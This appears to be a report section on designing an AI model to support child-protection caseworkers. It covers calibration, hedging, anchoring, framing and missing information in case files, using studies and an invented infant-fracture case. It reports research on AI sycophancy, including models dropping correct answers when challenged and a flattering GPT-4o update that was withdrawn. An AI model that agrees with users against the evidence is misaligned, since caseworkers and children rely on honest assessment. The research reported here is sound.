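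Only someone who had been there could answer some of those questions, such as what colour a kiosk on a Madrid street corner was on a particular day. The stronger models usually gave about 25 percent confidence in their answers to these, as a person who was guessing should. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to work with an incomplete file. But the missing bone test is harder to notice than an obviously unanswerable question, because nothing in the hospital letter draws attention to it.

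The closest evidence on forecasts about individual people comes from education. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 overestimated by about 33 percentage points how often learners would get a step of a problem right. With more context, the error grew to about 47 points, and the model became only slightly better at predicting which learners would succeed. GPT-4.1 is now an old model. But caseworkers will give an assistant the whole file, expecting more information to improve its judgement, so agencies should test whether it does.

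Newer models will not necessarily be better calibrated. *Position* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a standard part of training, can make calibration worse. None of these tests covers child protection or the newest models on sale at the end of 2026, so an agency cannot apply their calibration figures to its own assistant.

### How wording changes what people do

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without such phrases (75 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent) and answered more questions correctly (73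 percent, compared with 64 percent).

The improvement came from questions that the AI got wrong. People who saw the first-person hedges answered 48 percent of these correctly, compared with 33 percent without hedges. But people who had no AI at all answered 65 percent correctly, so the hedges restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Kim and her co-authors placed the hedges at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. Hedges that appeared mainly on doubtful answers might help more.

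Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96 percent of the time. They relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, 68 percent of the time. People may therefore assume that an assistant is fairly sure when it doesn't mention doubt.

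The length of an explanation also affects how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from an AI's explanation whether its answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probabilities, so that doubtful answers came with "I am not sure", people's confidence was better justified and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old, but the finding about length concerns human readers and may well still hold.

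A later experiment suggests that an assistant should not simply add more detail about its uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions and AI answers. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw doubtful words highlighted in red. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to check outside sources. None of the formats reliably improved participants' answers.

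This result is a reason for the assistant not to list its uncertainties separately, since the caseworker might read a careful list of doubts instead of opening the hospital letter. The assistant could reduce that risk by naming a document to open or a person to call for each important doubt. Nobody has tested whether this works with caseworkers, who have more training and more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments.

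### Constant hedging and false precision

Critics of hedging are largely right that readers learn to skip warnings if every sentence has one, because a hedge is informative only if some claims have one and others do not. Kim and her co-authors also found that people who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25. Since each participant answered only eight questions, the experiment cannot show whether people stop noticing hedges after months of use.

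Adding more hedges does not make a warning stronger either. Listeners tend to average the probability words they hear, according to older research that Duan and colleagues cite. An assistant that adds "possibly" to "very unlikely" may therefore make the event sound more probable.

The assistant should state plain facts without hedging, as in "The file contains no bone test results," and express doubt where it could change tomorrow's recommendation. Microsoft's design guidance suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" and warns that such phrases can backfire and need testing with real users. The warning is sound, but the reader cannot tell what the 60 percent measures, which is also the problem with the 70 percent in the earlier example.

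The opposite complaint about numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. A figure of 37 percent suggests that it came from counting cases. If the assistant has only formed an impression of the file, the figure is misleading, and it could decide the case, because 37 and 38 percent fall on opposite sides of the 37.5 percent threshold. Rounding to the nearest five does not solve the problem, because 35 and 40 percent also fall on opposite sides.

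But avoiding numbers does not remove the imprecision. A caseworker who reads "likely" will have some probability in mind, and the Danish results suggest that her manager may have quite a different one. If they wrote down their numbers, say 40 and 80 percent, they would at least know that they disagree.

The assistant should choose how to express an estimate based on where the estimate comes from. If someone has counted similar cases, the assistant should give the frequency and say which group of cases was counted. If nobody has, it can say which way the evidence points and what would change that view, but it should not volunteer a percentage. If the caseworker needs a number anyway, for example to compare with a threshold, the assistant can offer a wide range and call it a guess.

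### A weak answer and a better one

Suppose the caseworker asks, "How likely is it that the baby will be hurt at home?" A weak answer would be:

"I am 75% confident that this baby is at high risk. The injury was very likely inflicted, although other explanations are possible. I can make mistakes."

The first sentence gives a number without stating what it measures, and the number isn't based on a count of cases. "High risk" could mean that an injury is likely or that it would be severe.

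The second sentence is about how the bone broke, but the caseworker asked about the future. It also leaves out the other explanations, so she cannot tell that a test could check one of them.

The last sentence is true of everything the assistant writes. It doesn't help her decide what to check tonight.

A better answer could contain these lines:

| Line | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "I can't tell from this file how the bone broke. An adult may have caused it, or an accident nobody saw, or a bone disease." | This covers what happened. It names the explanations and gives no percentages, because the assistant has no count of similar cases. |
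| "The file has no bone test results and no note that a doctor considered testing." | This is a fact about the file, so it needs no hedge. |
| "The risk at home depends heavily on the cause, and I have no reliable percentage for it. The score of 18 is not one." | This answers her question about the future and stops her from using the risk score as a substitute. |
| "Research on removal gives conflicting results. I can't judge a safety plan until you know who would supervise the baby." | This covers what an intervention would do. It also gives her something to arrange before tomorrow. |
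| "I'm not sure I have understood the medical details. Please read the hospital letter yourself, and ask the paediatrician tonight whether a bone disease could explain this fracture." | This covers the assistant's own competence. The hedge is in the first person, which worked best in the experiment by Kim and her co-authors, and it comes with a document to open and a person to call. |

The answer leaves out general medical background on infant fractures. A few paragraphs of it would probably make the caseworker trust the answer more without helping her judge whether it was right.

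## How the assistant should avoid anchoring the worker and itself

A caseworker usually asks the assistant more than one question. In the invented case, she might say that the parents seem devoted, argue with the assistant's answer, and come back two hours later with news from the hospital. By then both she and the assistant have stated a view, and either may stay closer to it than the evidence justifies.

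### Three effects that pull in different directions

Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or view one heard or stated. If the assistant estimates the risk of serious harm at home at 60 percent before the caseworker has formed an opinion, she may settle on 55 without asking how the assistant arrived at 60.

The assistant can also anchor on its own words, because a language model produces each reply from the whole conversation, including its earlier replies. Suppose the assistant leaned towards removal at six o'clock, and at eight the caseworker reports that a second radiologist thinks the baby's bones look thin. Its earlier argument for removal is still part of the input, and the model may fit the news into that argument when it should reassess the case from the start.

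Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view regardless of the evidence. If a caseworker writes that she is sure a parent injured a child, a sycophantic assistant will argue that she is right, just as it would have argued that the injury was an accident if she had been sure of that.

A safeguard against one effect can make another worse. Asking the caseworker for her view first stops the assistant from anchoring her, but a sycophantic assistant could then simply agree with her. Training the assistant to hold its position under pressure might make it discount the second radiologist.

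### How much weight advice deserves

Researchers who study advice often measure its influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A caseworker who starts at 30 percent, hears advice of 60 and moves to 50 gives the advice a weight of 20 / 30, or 0.67. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

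A high weight is an error only when the advice deserves less. Suppose that neither the caseworker nor the assistant guesses too high or too low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. If *a* is the typical size of her errors and *b* the typical size of the assistant's (strictly, their standard deviations), the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is:

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and the caseworker's 0.67 is somewhat too high. If the assistant's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8 and she moved too little. If they are typically twice the size, the best weight is 0.2 and she moved much too far. To tell whether its staff rely on the assistant too much, an agency therefore needs to know both the weight they give it and how accurate they and the assistant are on that kind of question.

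In practice, the caseworker's and the assistant's errors are related because both read the same file. Sycophancy makes them more closely related. Suppose the assistant would have said 60 percent from the file alone, but says 40 because the caseworker has mentioned her own estimate of 30. If she gives this advice the same weight of 0.67, she ends at about 37 percent instead of 50. The decision threshold in the earlier example was 37.5 percent, so she would favour removal at 50 percent but leaving the baby at home at 37. Her weight of advice is identical in both cases, so an agency that monitored only this measure would miss the problem.

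The measure also does not show why someone moved. If the assistant points to a line in the hospital letter that the caseworker had overlooked, going all the way from 30 to 60 may be a sensible response to evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed their rating gave mixed reasons, including that they had missed a finding. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A caseworker who becomes surer without opening another document may also be trusting the assistant over their own judgement.

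### Wrong suggestions and expert readers

The largest measured effects of wrong advice on professionals come from medical imaging. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

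| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may exist because the right ones helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated product. They had also just seen it get ten images in a row right.

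Experienced readers of medical scans may be more easily misled when an AI tool misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the share they caught fell from 71 to 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). They also looked at those images slightly less closely. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they did better than they had unaided.

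False alarms did mislead beginners in a brain-scan study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports that inexperienced readers called 63.3 percent of the scans in question unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 percent when it raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers called 63.3 percent unremarkable either way. Both studies are small, with ten readers and nine. Together they suggest that experience protects people better against a false alarm than against a missing alarm, which makes the missing bone test a danger even for a senior caseworker.

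The closest experiment to a removal decision is Trail (2024), *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*. About 250 people, mostly lawyers but also ten judges and some law students, decided two cases as if they were the judge. The cases came from real disputes in Texas, one about a ten-year-old and one about a five-year-old. Participants rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to order the child into state custody. They then saw a randomly assigned low, medium or high risk score and answered again.

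People who saw a high score ended up more willing to take the child into custody than people who saw a low one, by about 0.6 points for the ten-year-old and 0.8 points for the five-year-old. Even a medium score raised support for custody compared with a low one. People's first answer was still the best predictor of their second, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

The lawyers were not necessarily wrong to change their answers. Trail had told them the model was 90 percent accurate, which is better than any real tool he discusses, and a score that good would deserve some weight. The second set of questions also began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which invites a change. His result shows that a score can change legal judgements about removal even after people have committed to an answer, but not how much of the change was excessive.

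### Caseworkers and their own first view

Advice from a machine is only one source of anchors. *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (Munro, 1999) analysed all 45 available reports of British child abuse inquiries published between 1973 and 1994. A quarter of the reports criticised nobody. The most persistent criticism in the others was that professionals were slow to revise their judgements as contrary evidence built up.

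In 14 cases, workers had investigated an allegation and found little or no risk. The inquiries blamed them for failing to check that first assessment more widely or to reconsider it when further reports came in, but not for the assessment itself. Leanne White's social worker looked into one allegation, saw no grounds for concern, and then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbours.

Workers were sceptical mainly about evidence against their existing view. Ten reports discussed what children had told social workers. Seven children denied abuse or supported their parents' account of an accident, and the social workers believed all seven, though the inquiries later concluded that six had been lying. Three children said that someone was abusing them. The social workers believed none of them, and all three were telling the truth.

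Inquiries mostly follow a child's death, so Munro's sample contains few families whom workers wrongly judged dangerous. The two exceptions were in Cleveland and Orkney, where social workers removed large numbers of children over suspected sexual abuse. Those workers were likewise criticized for being over-confident in their first assessments. Inquiries also judge with hindsight, but Munro found support in a separate study of 120 case conferences, where later reviews usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was deficient.

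In the invented case, the first view might come from the two old neglect referrals. A caseworker who starts the file there already thinks of the household as neglectful when she reads about the fracture. If she asks the assistant to summarise the concerns about the family, it will probably list only concerns.

The wording of a summary can have a similar influence. A framing effect occurs when the way facts are presented changes how people judge them. "The parents have offered no explanation for the injury" and "nobody has yet established how the injury happened" are both true of the invented case, but the first sounds like an accusation. *Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) tested for this effect in a randomised experiment, in which 411 social workers read a written case and assessed the family's situation, its strengths and the risk to the children.

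Whenever an assistant summarises a file, it chooses how to frame the case. It should attribute judgements to the people who made them ("the 2019 caller described the home as dirty") and include facts in the family's favour without waiting to be asked.

### Models that hold on and models that give in

A language model can stick to an answer because it is on the page, and still give way too easily when someone objects. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had models answer a question with two options and then gave them advice from another model. The models changed their answer less often when their first choice was visible than when the researchers hid it. They also gave too much weight to advice against their choice, compared with advice in its favour.

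In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to match the challenge in about 58 percent of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44 percent of cases and from right to wrong in about 15 percent. Most of the changes were therefore improvements, which a model that never changed its answers would have missed. The changes from right to wrong are the worrying ones for child protection, because a caseworker who objects to a correct answer usually can't look up the right one.

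Training is part of the reason an assistant tends to agree with the worker. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A third experiment more closely resembles an evening's work on a case. Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), gave 15 models the same tasks both all at once and in pieces over several messages. Performance averaged 39 percent lower when the information came in pieces. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message, most of the loss disappeared.

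Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and none of the tasks involved a family. An agency should treat the results as a list of faults to look for in its own assistant. Laban and colleagues' results point to giving the model everything at once as a remedy, which takes very little effort.

### Asking for the worker's view first

If the caseworker writes down her own judgment before she sees the assistant's assessment, the assistant can't have influenced it. Two experiments tested versions of this approach.

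In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

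The flags themselves affected what radiologists reported. The software showed a red triangle when the AI's confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below that threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. For those who judged first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. A label such as "high risk" next to an assistant's estimate could cause the same kind of jump.

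But the radiologists who judged first hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was about 5 percent of the judgements where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 94 percent of the time and both groups of radiologists about 90 percent, so those who judged first probably missed some good corrections. Judging first had anchored them to their own answers instead of the AI's. Designers of such a step for caseworkers should expect them to defend what they have written, as the workers in Munro's inquiries did.

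Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they saw advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

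When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those in the three slower designs. The slower designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all meals, whether the advice was right or wrong, the slower designs made no difference to accuracy. The three designs did about equally well, so deciding first may work mainly because it makes people stop and think.

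These results support asking for the caseworker's view, but in a form she can easily abandon. The assistant could ask for a rough range, her main reason, and one fact that would change her mind. The agency should not use these first answers to grade its staff, because that would give caseworkers a reason to defend their answers. Munro recommends treating a change of mind as a sign of good practice.

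To limit sycophancy, the software should withhold the caseworker's opinion from the assistant until the assistant has written its own assessment. It should still share her observations, because they are evidence. If she saw the father handle the baby roughly on the ward, the assistant needs to know that, but it doesn't yet need to know that she thinks he "would never hurt a child". The software could ask for observations and opinions separately, then show her view and the assistant's side by side, with the facts on which they differ. Nobody appears to have tested this with caseworkers, and some will mix observation and opinion even if the form is well designed.

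### Setting out the case for each option

English courts already require a comparison of the options that works against anchoring. In the Court of Appeal's *Re B-S (Children)* (2013), a mother wanted to oppose the adoption of her two children after her life had markedly improved. She lost, but the judges used the case to criticise the quality of the evidence councils were submitting to support adoption. One social worker had written that a child needed "a safe, stable and nurturing environment" and that adoption would provide security, but had written almost nothing about the alternatives.

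The Court of Appeal held that the evidence must give the arguments for and against every realistic option. It also said judges must avoid "linear" reasoning, in which a judge finds a fault in the mildest option and rejects it, does the same with the next, and finally adopts the most drastic option because it is the only one left, without looking for faults in it. The court wanted the options compared side by side and encouraged the use of a "balance sheet".

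A chatbot conversation easily becomes linear. The caseworker asks whether the baby would be safe at home, and the assistant lists the dangers. She asks whether a grandmother could supervise, and it lists the problems with that. Removal then seems to follow, although neither of them has mentioned what removal would do to the baby. The assistant should therefore answer a question about one option by comparing all the realistic ones. In the invented case it might write:

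| Option | Best case for it | Main weakness | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home now, with visits | The baby stays with the parents, and nothing in the file shows that they caused the fracture. | If one of them did, nobody would be there to prevent another injury. | Medical evidence of a disease or accident that explains the fracture |
| Safety plan while doctors investigate | It protects the baby for the days needed to learn more. | It depends on the person supervising, and it could drag on. | A named supervisor and a date for the results |
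| Removal now | It ends the parents' unsupervised access to the baby. | It may separate a baby from parents who did nothing, and going home gets harder with time. | Evidence of abuse, or the lack of any reliable supervisor |

The table gives each option a similar amount of space, because a long paragraph on one and a line on another would sway the worker. The options run from least to most drastic, because English law starts with a preference for less intervention and a fixed order stops the assistant from putting its favourite first.

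A balance sheet can make a weak option look reasonable. The duty in *Re B-S* covers only realistic options, so if the parents had admitted injuring the baby, the assistant should leave out an unsupervised return home and say why. *Re B-S* also concerns adoption, and a caseworker with one evening can't prepare the evidence a court would expect months later. According to a later judgment, quoted in Family Law's *Court of Protection Practice 2024*, *Re B-S* was primarily directed to practice and did not change the law. Even so, the comparison takes only a few minutes and suits an early decision that may shape all the later ones.

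No experiment has tested whether such a table makes caseworkers less prone to anchoring. The best indirect support is a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Munro cites. People in the study became less over-confident in a judgement when they had to think of reasons it might be wrong. Munro suggests this works because it is easier to think of facts that fit a belief than facts that refute it. A worker who finds a family pleasant should therefore try to make the case that the children are at risk. An assistant can draft that case in seconds, but the worker may benefit less from reading it than from making it herself.

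### What would change the assessment, and starting again when it does

In the last column of the table, the assistant commits in advance to how particular facts would affect its advice. If it writes at six o'clock that medical evidence of bone disease would strengthen the case for a return home, the caseworker can check its eight o'clock answer against that. She can do the same with her own view. These commitments should be provisional, since a fact that neither of them foresaw may matter more than anything on the list.

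When the second radiologist's opinion arrives, the assistant should reassess the case from the whole file. The software would start a new conversation with all the documents, the caseworker's observations and the new opinion, but without the assistant's earlier answer. The results on hidden first answers and on information given in pieces both support this. The assistant can then compare the new assessment with the old one and tell the caseworker what changed.

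When the assistant starts fresh, its assessment might change for reasons unrelated to the radiologist's opinion, because language models can give different answers to the same input. The software can check this by running the new assessment several times with the opinion and several times without it. If the answers vary as much within each set as between the two sets, the opinion has made no clear difference, and the assistant should say so.

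The caseworker may also object without adding any facts, for example by writing, "I've met these parents and I think you're wrong." The assistant should ask what she saw that the file lacks. If she describes something relevant, it should reassess. If she points out a flaw in its reasoning, it should correct the flaw, because a good argument can justify a change without new evidence. If she only repeats her view more firmly, it could reply, "I understand that you disagree. I have no new information since my last answer, so my assessment is the same. We differ mainly on how much we can conclude from the parents' behaviour on the ward."

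When an assistant changes its assessment, it should state the old view, the new one and the reason for the change. Otherwise the caseworker can't tell whether the assistant learned something or gave in to pressure.

### Time, annoyance and lost benefit

These steps may take less time than expected. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, although the times varied so much that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. A caseworker might need two or three minutes to write down a range and a reason, far less than she needs to read the hospital letter.

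Annoyance is a more serious objection to the slower designs. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found these designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked a system most tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful than the others did. An agency that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore lean towards the design that protects its staff least. The slower designs also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, at least on the full task of choosing both what to remove and what to replace it with, so an agency can't assume that every worker will benefit equally.

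The largest drawback of judging before seeing the AI's advice may be that people then fail to use good advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, on findings about which radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent. As a rough estimate from those figures, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 2 / (2 + 4) of the time, or one case in three.

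In the meal experiment, the slower designs gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and, judging by the published averages, lost about 5 when it was right. At those rates, slowing people down helps overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Both estimates are imprecise and count every error as equally bad, which is untrue of removals. But they show why a step that helps when an assistant is often wrong can do harm when it is rarely wrong.

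The loss matters because advice can protect children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that giving supervisors a risk score reduced later reports of maltreatment. If an assistant's users routinely write down a view and then defend it, some of that kind of benefit would be lost.

The assistant should therefore use the full procedure only for questions of judgement, such as how the bone broke, how dangerous the home is, and whether to seek removal. If the caseworker asks for the date of the second referral, the assistant should just tell her. If it notices an urgent fact, such as a note that the hospital will discharge the baby tonight, it should tell her at once and ask for her opinion afterwards.

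## How the assistant should handle missing or unreliable information

Every family's file has gaps, and most of them don't matter to the decision. In the invented case, the file has no bone test results, and it doesn't show who lives in the home now, what came of the two old neglect referrals, or whether the parents took the baby to routine health checks. The caseworker has to notice these gaps herself if the assistant mentions none of them, but if it mentions them all, she has to work out in one evening which ones could change her advice.

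### How facts go missing

The reason a fact is missing usually determines who can supply it.

| Why the fact is missing | Possible example in the invented case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | No doctor considered a bone disease. | The paediatrician |
| Somebody asked but didn't write down the answer | A nurse asked who was with the baby that day and made no note. | The nurse |
| The record is out of date | The old referrals describe the household before the baby was born. | The parents, or a home visit |
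| Another agency has it | Police have been called to the address, but the agency's file doesn't mention it. | The police |
| Only one side has told it | The referrals give the callers' accounts and no reply from the family. | The parents |
| A summary left it out | The hospital letter omits a radiologist's remark about thin bones. | The full X-ray report |

A file often doesn't show why information is missing. If a baby's file contains no bone test results, perhaps no doctor thought of a test, or a doctor decided against one without recording it, or the result is in the hospital's own system. The assistant should therefore write "The file contains no bone test results", because "Nobody has tested the baby" claims more than the file shows. The caseworker can find out whether the baby was tested by calling the ward.

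Information in the file can also be unreliable. If a caller said in 2019 that the home was dirty and three later documents repeat it, all four documents rest on one observation. The assistant should trace the claim to the first document and tell the caseworker who made it, how that person knew, and whether anyone checked.

Documents can also contradict each other. If one ward note records that the mother found the baby crying at noon and another records that the father did at two o'clock, the assistant should quote both and leave the conflict unresolved. The parents may have changed their story, or a nurse may have made a mistake. If the assistant gave only the more plausible version, the caseworker would not know to ask about the difference.

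### What an empty record shows

When a family's file has no record of violence, how strongly that suggests there was none depends on whether anyone looked for it.

Suppose 20 of every 100 households like this one are violent. In one agency, caseworkers ask every family about violence. They record it in 14 of the 20 violent households and never record it where there is none. Of the 86 households with no record of violence, 6 are violent, or about 7 percent. In another agency nobody asks, and a police report reveals the violence in only one of the 20 households. Of the 99 households there with no record, 19 are violent, or about 19 percent.

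In these invented figures, an empty record cuts the probability of violence by almost two thirds at the first agency but hardly changes it at the second, even though the files would look identical. An assistant should therefore say whether the file shows that anyone asked about violence, who they asked, and whether that person's partner was in the room. It should also say when a search has failed, since Allegheny's faulty queries displayed a zero for families who did have a record.

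Language models and people both have trouble with this distinction. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) had models read reports on child protection cases in the Swiss canton of Zurich and judge whether each parent cooperated with social workers. The models could answer that the parent did not cooperate, that the parent cooperated or had begun to, or that the report contained no evidence. The researchers told them to use only what the report documented and to choose "no evidence" instead of guessing.

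The researchers compared the models' answers with the agreed judgements of two experts on 100 reports. The best model, an open model from the Qwen3 family, matched the experts 78 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89 percent when the researchers merged "cooperation present" with "no evidence". They did this because the experts had also struggled to tell the two categories apart and neither involves evidence of a problem.

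Researchers who want to count uncooperative parents can reasonably group all other parents together. For a caseworker, that grouping would give the same label to a father who keeps every appointment and a father nobody has contacted. An assistant should distinguish between these cases, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

Stoll and colleagues also noticed that social workers write down resistance but mention cooperation only occasionally. If a caseworker saw a mother every week and recorded no trouble, the lack of notes is mildly reassuring. But earlier research found that social workers contact mothers sooner and more often, so a lack of notes about a father may mean only that nobody spoke to him. The best model was correct for 93 percent of mothers and 85 percent of fathers, and the two experts also agreed less often about fathers. A better model can't recover information that nobody recorded,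 so the assistant should describe the state of the record separately for each parent.

### Which gaps could change the decision

The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if someone obtains a missing fact first. In the earlier example, the probability of serious harm at home was 0.30 and the threshold for removal was 0.375. The bone test could raise that probability to about 0.79 or lower it to about 0.05, and the caseworker would act differently depending on the result.

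Suppose she could also find out whether the parents took the baby to a routine health check. The probability of harm would rise to 0.34 if they missed it and fall to 0.25 if they went. Both figures are below the threshold, so the answer can't change this decision.

| Missing fact | Probability of harm after a bad answer | Probability of harm after a good answer | Expected loss once she knows | Value of knowing |
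|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone test result | 0.79 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 22.8 |
| Health check | 0.34 | 0.25 | 30 | 0 |

Without either fact, her best choice is to leave the baby at home, with an expected loss of 30. Waiting for the test would cut that to 9.2, as calculated earlier, and 2 of the 9.2 comes from the safety plan. The test result alone is therefore worth 30 − (9.2 − 2) = 22.8.

Several minor facts can matter together. Suppose another missing fact is just as informative as the health check and independent of it. Both answers would be bad about three times in ten. The probability of harm would then reach about 0.38, just over the threshold, and the caseworker would favour removal. But looking up both facts would still be worth only about 0.4, because removal is barely better than leaving the baby at home when the probability is so close to the threshold. So the assistant can usually set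 minor gaps aside, but it should tell the caseworker if many of them could shift the decision in the same direction.

Some missing information matters even though it doesn't change the probability of harm. If nobody knows whether the Indian Child Welfare Act covers the child, the caseworker can't tell which legal standard applies. If the file doesn't name a relative who could supervise the parents, the caseworker can't tell whether a safety plan is possible. The assistant would miss both gaps if it looked only for facts about danger.

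In a real case the assistant would rarely have reliable probabilities for the table. For each gap, it can instead ask whether any plausible answer would change what the caseworker advises tomorrow. The bone test result could change that advice, but the health check probably would not.

The assistant must also consider how long each fact takes to get. The caseworker can probably reach the ward tonight, but a bone test result may take days. When she calls, she can ask whether the hospital has ordered a test and when the result is due, so that she can work out how long a safety plan would have to last.

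### Why a complete list fails

An assistant could find dozens of gaps in almost any file. If it listed them all with equal weight, the bone test might appear between the father's employment history and a missing phone number for the family doctor. Two dozen gaps would take the caseworker four hours at ten minutes a call. She would more likely skim the list or learn to ignore such lists.

A complete list of gaps also makes the assistant look better than it is. If something later goes wrong, the relevant gap will have been on the list, so the developer can say that the assistant warned the caseworker, even though a warning listed seventeenth is unlikely to have made her call the hospital.

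If the assistant lists only a few gaps, it may rank them badly and leave out the one that matters. It should therefore show the gaps that could change the advice, say how many others it found, and let the caseworker open the rest. An agency can also require answers to certain questions before any removal, such as who lives in the home and whether anyone has asked about violence. Fixed questions help find gaps that recur in many families, but they wouldn't reveal the missing bone test unless somebody had thought of broken bones when writing them. An assistant that has read the hospital letter could notice that gap.

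### What models miss in case files

The British government already encourages social workers to search files with AI. In November 2026 it published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support among the uses. The Department for Education's guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory and applies to England.

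In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a search of this kind with a large Canadian child welfare agency. They used Llama 3.1, a small open model from 2024, to identify which of 6,031 case notes from 100 families showed work on one of the family's agreed goals, such as getting mental health treatment. One of the researchers also read every note and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

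| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher (kappa) | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa fell in the longer cases mainly because the model marked too many notes as relevant. These rates imply that the model marked about 70 percent of the notes in cases of 233 to 387 days, so a caseworker who read only the marked notes would save little time.

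The model missed an almost constant share of the relevant notes, so it missed more of them in longer cases. The longest cases averaged about 124 notes per family, and the model missed seven or eight relevant notes in each. A caseworker who relied on the search would have no sign that the missed notes existed.

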